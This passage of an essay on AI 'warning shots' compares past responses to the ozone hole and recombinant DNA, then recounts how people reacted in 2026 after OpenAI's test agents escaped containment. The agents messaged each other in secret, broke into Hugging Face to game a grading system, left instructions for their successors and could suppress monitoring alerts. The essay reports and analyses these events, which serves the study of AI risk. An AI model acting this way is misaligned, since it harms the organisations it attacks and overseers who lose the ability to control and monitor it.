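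For eleven years this remained a theory. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the computer models gave different and sometimes contradictory forecasts each time scientists refined them, and that thirty years of measurements showed no significant loss over the middle latitudes. The United Nations' environment programme adopted a research plan in 1977 but did not decide to draft a convention until 1981, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). Governments adopted the convention in Vienna in 1985, but it covered only research, monitoring and cooperation.

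Then three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* dates their paper to 16 May 1985. The paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), pointed out that recent models had suggested changes would stay small for at least another decade. Satellites had been passing over the hole for years, but their programmers had set the computers to discard any reading so far below the expected range.

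Benedick says the concentration of chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any effect on ozone before it passed about two parts per billion and the ozone began to collapse. Anyone who judged the danger by the damage so far would have seen no danger until the collapse was well under way.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the paper appeared. They spent about 19 of those months preparing to negotiate and nine negotiating. Konrad von Moltke, who was pressing for the treaty, told Meadows (1987) that it went beyond anything he could have imagined a year earlier.

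Much of the speed came from work done before the shock. In March 1985, two months before the paper appeared, governments meeting in Vienna passed a resolution that let the UN's environment programme start talks on binding limits. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits that resolution for the quick response. Since 1977, American law had also let the government regulate any substance it could "reasonably" expect to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. Then in September 1986, three months before the formal talks opened, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls.

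European companies did the most to slow the negotiations. Their executives sat on official delegations, and the American team once found a European Community instruction on the letterhead of the French manufacturer Atochem. The American position also nearly collapsed. In early 1987, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies reopened the scientific argument (National Security Archive, 2024). That May, White House economists calculated that a freeze and a 20% cut would bring benefits worth about 100 times the cost. On 18 June President Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option the State Department supported.

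Nobody had yet proved what caused the hole, and most scientists thought it might be a natural anomaly. Proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988, six months after the signing. If governments had waited for it and then taken another 28 months, they would have signed in July 1990. (Proof might have made the talks quicker, of course.)

Carrying out the agreement took far longer. The treaty came into force in January 1989 and gave industrialised countries until 2000 to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990, governments tightened this to a complete phase-out. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the ozone layer is expected to recover by 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Because the damage was reversible, signing five years later would have meant more cancers but would probably not have made a treaty pointless. The ozone history therefore shows how long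 a response can take, but not that one would be fast enough for a danger with a hard deadline.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists responded much faster to a danger they might create themselves. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but eventually agreed to hold off.

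By 1974, according to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists elsewhere were planning the same type of experiment that Berg had given up two years before. That April he gathered a small group at MIT, and on 26 July they published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

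Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it. Seven months later, in February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The NIH paid for most of this research in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

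It helped that the letter asked only a small profession, mostly dependent on one funder, to pause a few experiments for a limited time. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thought it mattered most that the scientists had raised the alarm about their own work, and that they finished before an entrenched opposition could form. They also had a selfish reason to hurry. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate would bring crippling restrictions.

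Opposition soon followed. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. One of the inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules in the race to clone insulin that followed. Berg himself doubted that the same approach would work for disputes in which people had money at stake or deep moral disagreements. Frontier AI now has far more money behind it than gene cloning had in 1974.

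The moratorium is also easier to praise because it required so little sacrifice and the danger turned out to be small. A critic could call it a well-run response to a false alarm, since biologists have now done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health.

| | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|
| From first warning to wide recognition | 1974 to May 1985: about 11 years | Summer 1971 to July 1974: 3 years |
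| Agreeing on a response | To September 1987: 28 months | To February 1975: 7 months |
| Organising it | To January 1989: 15 months | To July 1976: 17 months |
| Carrying it out | Cuts over the following decade or more | A pause from the first day, then rules |

The dividing lines are rough, since people argued about the ozone hole long after May 1985. The biggest difference is in the last row. The biologists took about as long as the diplomats to organise permanent rules, but the delay mattered much less because the riskiest work had already stopped.

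### Seven doublings

For AI, the danger keeps changing while people negotiate. Researchers often measure an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, in terms of how long a skilled person would need for them. Some estimates from 2026, including Anthropic's, have this length doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the 28 months between the ozone-hole paper and the Montreal Protocol would contain seven doublings:

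28 ÷ 4 = 7, and 2⁷ = 128

By the time governments signed a treaty to regulate AI, AI systems would handle tasks 128 times as long as the systems that raised the alarm could handle. If the earlier systems could do an hour's work by themselves, the later ones could do 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. By the time the treaty came into force, task length would have doubled nearly eleven times, an increase by a factor of about 1,900.

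This is an illustration, not a forecast. The four-month doubling time is a recent rate and may not hold. If it grew to a year, the factor would be about 5 instead of 128, and if AI systems took over more of the research that improves them, the factor could be much higher. Task length is also a poor measure of danger. Chlorine over Antarctica tripled without doing any harm before it crossed a threshold. AI might likewise become dangerous only on the seventh doubling, or on the first.

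Governments could also write rules that go out of date more slowly. The Montreal Protocol set up expert panels and a procedure for revising its limits, and its list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. An AI treaty could limit the computing power used in training instead of describing particular systems. Companies might stop or slow training during the talks, as some did for a time in 2026, so there would be fewer doublings to catch up with.

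### Fast and slow takeoff

The same calculation works for other speeds. If task length doubles every d months and a response takes R months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) before the response is ready. The table applies this to parts of the two histories. Its last row adds the four years that governments spent drafting the Vienna Convention, to show how long the response would have taken if drafting had begun only when the ozone hole appeared.

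| Response | Months | Growth if doubling takes 12 months | Growth if it takes 4 months | Growth if it takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the MIT meeting to the moratorium letter | 3 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Formal ozone talks only | 9 | 1.7 times | 5 times | 512 times |
| Ozone-hole paper to protocol | 28 | 5 times | 128 times | 268 million times |
| The same, with the convention still to write | 76 | 81 times | 524,000 times | No meaningful figure |

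The largest numbers show only that the response would come far too late. People might also have drafted the convention faster after a shock. Still, at a four-month doubling time, doing the groundwork in advance reduces the factor from about half a million to 128.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, which lasts for years, people can make a first attempt at regulation, see where it fails and repair it, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. They will probably also see more incidents, each of which is another chance to reach shared recognition. But the extra time also lets opposition to regulation grow. In Kokotajlo's slow-takeoff example, AIs earn too much money for anyone to restrain them. The response then takes longer because more people stand to lose from it.

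American chemical companies accepted controls on CFCs before the formal talks began, and once the treaty had guaranteed a market for substitutes, companies found them sooner and more cheaply than predicted. It is less clear what could substitute for a more powerful AI. A company could sell narrower systems instead, but it would worry about rivals that kept building more powerful ones.

In a fast takeoff, lasting weeks or months, no treaty process would finish in time. Berg's small group took three months to get from a meeting to a published letter, and even that would be too slow for some fast takeoffs, including the one in AI 2027, where people have about two months after the leak. One advantage may be that fewer people would depend on the new systems, and only one company might have to stop. A dozen engineers or one government could then be enough, if they knew what to look for and had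 the authority to act that day.

AI might improve quickly while society adopts it slowly. *My AI Opinions* uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. If an AI can take over only after people have put it in charge of factories, offices and armies, a long gap gives them useful lead time. But if the danger comes from a system inside a laboratory, a long gap is misleading, because most people will judge AI by what it does at work and greatly underestimate the systems that already exist.

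People who expect a slow takeoff can reasonably wait for better evidence before accepting an expensive halt, as long as they prepare one in the meantime. People who expect a fast takeoff have to treat today's weak and disputed signs as possibly the last they will get. This explains a good deal of the disagreement over whether to wait for a warning shot, since two people can agree on what an incident shows and still disagree about how much time is left.

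Some preparation would help under either assumption. Kokotajlo and others have drafted *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed policy path for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A written plan can shorten the first stage, because people will argue over a text instead of starting from nothing. But in May 1985 the UN's environment programme had permission from governments to begin, which is more useful than a plan.

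## How did people respond when AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026?

Until 2026, people who argued about warning shots had to rely on invented examples or disasters unrelated to AI. In July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. The damage was limited, and nobody had to guess whether an AI was responsible, because OpenAI admitted within days that its models had done it.

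### Ten days from attack to culprit

The main attack took place over the weekend of 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face told its users that an autonomous AI system had carried out a break-in from start to finish. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), nobody yet knew which model was behind it. The company assumed that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or a freely available one, and reported the break-in to the police.

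At that point people knew something was wrong and an AI was involved, but they had good reason to think a human criminal was using it as a new tool. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

Hugging Face advised other companies to have more AI ready for defence. It had used AI to spot the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first had blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so it used a model it could run on its own computers. Under the announcement, one reader likened the situation to the plot of the second *Terminator* film, and another to the third.

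OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face, and the company told the public on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| May to early July | OpenAI staff notice some of the agents' misbehaviour | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An AI did it, for reasons unknown |
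| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Whose AI it was, and that nobody had ordered the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI and independent investigators publish reports | How many agents took part, and how they worked together |

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to late May, when one team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The leaders who handled the failure didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, so staff repaired the service and testing resumed. The company had much of the evidence needed for an early warning, but the people who could have acted on it hadn't put it together.

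In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee said the attack felt like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the internet, which the company realised when the model emailed a researcher. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that the most surprising part of the affair was that people were surprised. It cites an earlier attack on a water utility by hackers using Anthropic's model Claude. The hackers had no plan to touch the physical equipment, but Claude identified the relevant systems and planned a way to reach them.

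Attribution came five days after Hugging Face's announcement, which is very quick, but it depended on OpenAI's willingness to speak. California and New York had recently passed laws that make large AI companies report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that these laws apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that lobbying had weakened it and that an earlier version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

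### A warning of what?

By the end of August, few people disputed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. People still disagreed about what kind of event it was, and their views implied different remedies.

The phrase "warning shot" spread quickly. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the incident would finally lead to safety regulation. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) used the phrase for the narrower danger that hospitals, banks and public utilities could face similar attacks. In August, OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world". By then people were using the phrase both for the need for better passwords and for the possibility that nobody will be able to control the next generation of AI, which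 fits Gwern's remark that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation.

Others called it a loss of control. Observers told Booth it was the first real case of something researchers had long feared. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI couldn't contain this one.

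The August reports gave this reading more support. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR found that 1,206 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages, and that more than 700 of them took part in the attack (Muncaster, *OpenAI*, 2026). By the end of August it was clear that hundreds of agents had divided up the work among themselves, whereas in July a reader could still have thought that a single program had escaped.

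The agents were cheating on a test of their hacking skills, not trying to harm anyone. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the right answers but believed the marking system would also check how they had found them, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. The system made no such check, so they gained nothing. People can therefore reasonably hold that the agents were beyond control but not hostile. Anyone waiting for an AI to show malice before changing their mind would not have seen it in July.

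Security specialists often treated the attack as a more advanced version of a familiar problem. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it a "wake-up call" and warned that intrusions by AI could become one of the most common kinds of cyberattack, according to Digital Trends. The British government urged companies to strengthen their defences. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the remedies are old, such as isolating anything that runs code and watching how automated accounts use their passwords.

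Still others blamed OpenAI for a badly designed test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the test environment had never been truly sealed. She had previously audited the safety of nuclear plant systems, which often have no internet connection. Cris Thomas, a security expert quoted by Muncaster, said that humans had rented the servers, lowered the safeguards and kept the experiment running after the warning signs appeared. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known hacker, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI had made the announcement mainly for public relations and only secondarily as a confession.

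Thomas and Hobbhahn could both be right, because a company that carelessly lets its AI escape has still lost control of it. But blaming an insecure test environment makes the solution sound much easier. If that was the only problem, OpenAI can secure the environment and carry on, and its rivals don't need to do anything. The researchers Axios cites doubt that better security will be enough as agents become more capable.

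### The companies slow down, for a while

OpenAI did not act alarmed by the attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about it, while other AI executives demanded more details. The following week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for the quick release of the company's latest model.

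A month later, OpenAI had locked away the model most responsible for the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company had slowed its most advanced work and helped gather industry support for an open letter of warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run.

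On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls "critical" for hacking ability. Later that month another agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of Astra's successor.

The attack wasn't the only cause of these decisions. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of what Astra could do, and it might have slowed down somewhat anyway. But the change between late July and late August is hard to explain without the attack.

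Other companies had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, and it later reported a fourth case. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These disclosures made it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's blunder. They also helped OpenAI, which could say that every major laboratory faced the same challenge.

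On 12 September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moved, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

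Like the games discussed earlier, the three steps differ in how much a company's choice depends on its rivals. A company gives up fairly little by having an outside evaluator, even if its rivals refuse to have one, so Anthropic could start alone. A company that slows down while its rivals don't may lose its place in the market, so it first needs some assurance that they will slow down too. The heads of three leading companies had now said publicly that they favoured more caution, and everybody knew that everybody had heard it. But the pledges that followed covered only outside evaluators.

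### Washington investigates and the President refuses

State attorneys general were among the first officials to press OpenAI, sending it a letter on 3 August about reports of internal "red flags" before the attack, including an agent that had left instructions for future versions of itself. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation and said that Americans deserved to know the details (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). He called OpenAI's leadership reckless and cited recent warnings that AI threatens human existence (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senators from both parties soon sent the company questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes this as a sign of growing concern in Washington that AI could escape human control.

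At the end of September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so it may not have been a response to the attack.

President Trump refused to slow AI development, arguing that doing so would give China an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees on safety, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Much of it relies on companies supervising themselves, as many were already promising to do.

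After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold regular talks. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, the US government publishes a report on a dangerous system and the Chinese government takes it for an American trick. A channel that both governments already use could make such a misunderstanding less likely, but either government could still disbelieve the other.

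### From October to December

California went further than the federal government. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones.

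Bonta dismissed the popular account of the attack as "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which doesn't mean they carried out 80 cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit unfairly singled it out.

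A prosecutor has a practical reason to tell the story this way, because a court can order a company to change its tests but can't order an AI agent to do so. The lawsuit therefore needs a human culprit, and it could restrain AI development even if the judge and most of the public never see AI itself as dangerous. No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of those reports.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several plans made at least partly in response to AI incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety group that intends to assess the causes of future AI failures and advise Congress quickly. A Democratic congresswoman was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and to make companies disclose and audit their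 use of AI to build better AI.

But these plans had to compete for attention. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned in November over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, then returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Congress became very interested in the company. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what lawmakers have promised to investigate from January 2027. On 1 December, two of its four latest entries concerned Nvidia, and the other two concerned government surveillance and Google's treatment of schools.

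### What the public thought before and after

Americans were already worried about AI before the attack. Quinnipiac University (2026) ran a poll in March (The Star, 2026, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*). In May, YouGov ran one for *The Economist* (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*), and CBS News surveyed 2,064 adults. After the attack, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran a poll in September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos ran one in October (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

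| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | AI's effect on daily life | 55% expected more harm than good, up 11 points in a year |
| YouGov for *The Economist*, May | The speed of AI development | 71% said too quick |
| CBS News/YouGov, 13–15 May | Whether federal policy will ensure that people use AI appropriately | About two-thirds said no |
| **After the attack** | | |
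| AP-NORC, September | The speed of AI development | 64% said too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, October | AI's effect on society | 57% said bad, 42% good |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, October | The risk that AI will hack secure systems | 73% said high |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, October | The risk of human extinction from AI | 33% said high |

The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast was seven points lower after the attack than before it. The two polls used different samples and may have worded the question differently, so the drop doesn't show that the attack reassured people. But the figures also don't support the claim that the July attack transformed public opinion. To measure the effect properly, one pollster would have had to ask the same question in June and August.

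The attack may have changed what people worry about. Nearly three-quarters of Americans, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, the danger the attack demonstrated. But there is no matching figure from before July, so it's impossible to tell how many already held that view.

About eight in ten also told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* poll in September found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These views differed little by party, but Democrats felt more urgency. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

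These polls measure people's own opinions, not what they think *other* Americans believe about AI or how many of them they expect to act. They are good evidence of widespread private belief but almost no evidence about shared recognition. The CBS News/YouGov result from May comes closest, because people who doubt that the government will act have less reason to think their own efforts will achieve anything. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up *The Terminator* and the likely loss of his job to self-driving trucks, then said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

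A pollster could fill this gap cheaply by asking people to guess what share of the country wants AI development to slow down, much as the researchers in Hong Kong asked students to guess how many others would march. If most people guessed 30% when the true figure was 64%, a public announcement like the mayor's over the loudspeaker could correct them. If they guessed correctly, the obstacle to resistance would be something other than people underestimating how many others agree with them.

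People did act together on a related issue, the building of data centres. In November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited it, including a complete ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In the article's survey of 1,000 adults in August, a month after the most famous AI attack in history, 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Even so soon after the attack, opponents cited environmental and local concerns more often than AI itself.

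### Scoring the attack as a warning

The attack meets some of the LessWrong post's eight conditions better than the post's own examples do, and fails others badly.

| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Likely | Yes, it happened |
| Timely | Probably, since people could still shut the agents down |
| Visceral | Hardly, because it hurt nobody and interrupted few people's lives |
| Sudden | Partly: the news broke in a day, but the scale emerged five weeks later |
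| Unexpected | For most of the public, though specialists had predicted something like it |
| Attribution | Yes, because OpenAI confessed |
| Backlash | Against OpenAI and data centres more than against building stronger AI |
| Response available | Only in part |

Attribution, which was expected to be one of the hardest conditions to meet, was one of the easiest here because the agents belonged to a company that kept records, reviewed them and published its findings. If the agents had come from a freely downloadable model on a rented server, the investigation might have stopped where it stood on 16 July, with a police report filed and the attacker still unknown. METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower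 one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The most serious failure was the lack of a prepared response. When the ozone hole appeared, a UN agency already had permission to begin talks on binding limits. But in July 2026 no American law governed the security of AI models that a company uses only internally, and nobody had agreed what a developer must do if its agents attacked someone. Senators could ask questions but had no procedure for halting a training run, so OpenAI set the terms of its own pauses.

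The weak emotional effect mattered too. Colonial Pipeline's customers remember queuing for petrol, but hardly anyone had a comparable experience in July. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. That would also have been a much more memorable warning.

### A missed alarm or one more push?

One could read the episode as a warning that people ignored. More than a thousand AI agents secretly cooperated, hundreds of them attacked a company, and their maker told the world to treat it as a warning. Six weeks after admitting responsibility, the maker began releasing a more capable model. By December the main federal bill was still being rewritten, and the President had dismissed the danger. An AI safety researcher who heard these events described in 2017 might have expected a stronger response.

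The other reading is that concern was already growing gradually, as Grace says it usually does, and the attack added to it. There is good evidence for this. In June, before the attack, Transformer published *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, about whether an Anthropic model had woken Washington up. Members of both parties wanted more information, and one congressman was preparing a bill to make companies test their most advanced models. Public distrust was also rising. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% in 2025. By Axios's dating, the trade commission's investigation began before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

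Concern among the public and in Congress appears to have risen gradually. If people had taken the attacks as a warning and then ignored it, one might instead expect concern to have risen sharply and then returned to normal. A Republican senator could cite the risk of extinction in an official inquiry without much embarrassment, which would have been harder ten years earlier, but the heads of the AI companies had already helped make that concern respectable in 2023.

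The AI companies fit this reading less well. OpenAI went from promoting a fast release to delaying its own training in about a month, and Amodei and Altman were soon publicly calling for a slower pace. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah had predicted that warnings would affect AI companies more than governments, and so far they look right. The attack came fairly close to being a fire alarm for the people who run these companies, though not for the country, because there are few of them, they understood the technical reports, and they could see one another react.

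A gradual response can still be too slow. Congress may well pass a law in 2027, which would be quick compared with the Montreal Protocol. But about 19 weeks passed between OpenAI's announcement and the beginning of December, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double once at the recent rate. The next incident may also be harder to trace. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that it had found agents inside the company that could suppress the alerts meant to catch them. In July, one of OpenAI's own alerts had led the company to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

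## Can people resist without recognising the threat together?

Whether people must recognise a threat together depends on who is trying to stop the AI, and how. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face without needing the public's agreement or attention, because the company controlled the model and a few people could give the order. But a strike by its engineers would have required each engineer to expect enough of the others to join.

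### Four kinds of resistance

Suppose an AI in a data centre outside a town has become dangerous. The townspeople could block the road and refuse to let in staff, fuel or spare parts. The government could send police to close the building. The company that runs the AI could switch it off. If copies were running abroad, several governments could agree to shut them all down at the same time.

| Kind of resistance | Who has to recognise the threat? | Do they have to know that others recognise it? |
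|---|---|---|
| Mass refusal or revolt | Enough people to make it work | Yes, or at least that enough others will act |
| Coercion by a state | The officials who can give the order | Yes, but only among themselves |
| Shutdown by the operator | Whoever controls the machines | No, unless rivals would carry on the work |
| Agreement between states | The leaders of every state whose help is essential | Yes, and they have to expect one another to comply |

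A blockade has the same problem as the water strike. The police have an easier time. An officer doesn't have to understand AI, or guess how many colleagues are worried about it, because officers normally obey orders and each knows that the others will. A working state has in effect solved the strikers' problem beforehand. (The solution can fail. Revolutions often succeed when soldiers begin to doubt that other soldiers will fire.)

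### One official can be enough

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had started work at the Food and Drug Administration the month before. She found the evidence of safety poor. The agency had 60 days to object, but the 60 days restarted each time she told the company that its application was incomplete, and she kept doing so. The company complained to her superiors. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, which it had caused in thousands of babies. By then Kelsey had kept it off the American market for more than a year, while the public was unaware of any danger.

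She could do this because the law barred companies from selling a new drug until its application had cleared the agency. An American AI company needs no such permission to train a model, so an official with a similar suspicion would first have to look for a law to use.

The people who run an AI company have this kind of authority over their own machines. In late November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company's head, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have objected, though share prices move for many reasons.

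But an operator has authority only over its own servers. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Anthropic's announcement, that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Amodei thinks voluntary action by individual companies won't be enough and wants laws that bind all of them. His proposals would let the authorities block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, which would put an AI inspector in something like Kelsey's position.

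### Fifty people and one cyberattack

Even when a government acts on private evidence, the people in it may interpret that evidence differently. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which the research organisation RAND ran four times with different groups, starting in spring 2025.

In each two-hour exercise, participants played senior officials advising the President on national security. They first learned that a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody could tell them who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories, for unknown reasons.

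In the first half, the response that participants wanted depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

A government would find it very hard to mobilise against China and work with it to defend computer networks in the same week. Suppose cooperation gains 1 if an AI is to blame and loses 4 if China is. As in the water strike, an official should then favour cooperation only if she is more than 80% sure that an AI is to blame. Two officials who are 75% and 85% sure will therefore vote in opposite directions, even though they nearly agree about who is to blame.

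The participants did find some "no-regret" responses, which made sense whoever was guilty. These included strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure, cutting off data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This is good evidence that officials can begin to contain an attack before they agree on who launched it. It is less clear that they could finish containing it, because all four groups thought the government's ability to shut down such systems was poor. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and ran them, some of them foreign.

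Two of the groups also discussed what the public should do. Some participants wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that this could wreck systems the country would need to end the crisis. Neither group reached a consensus.

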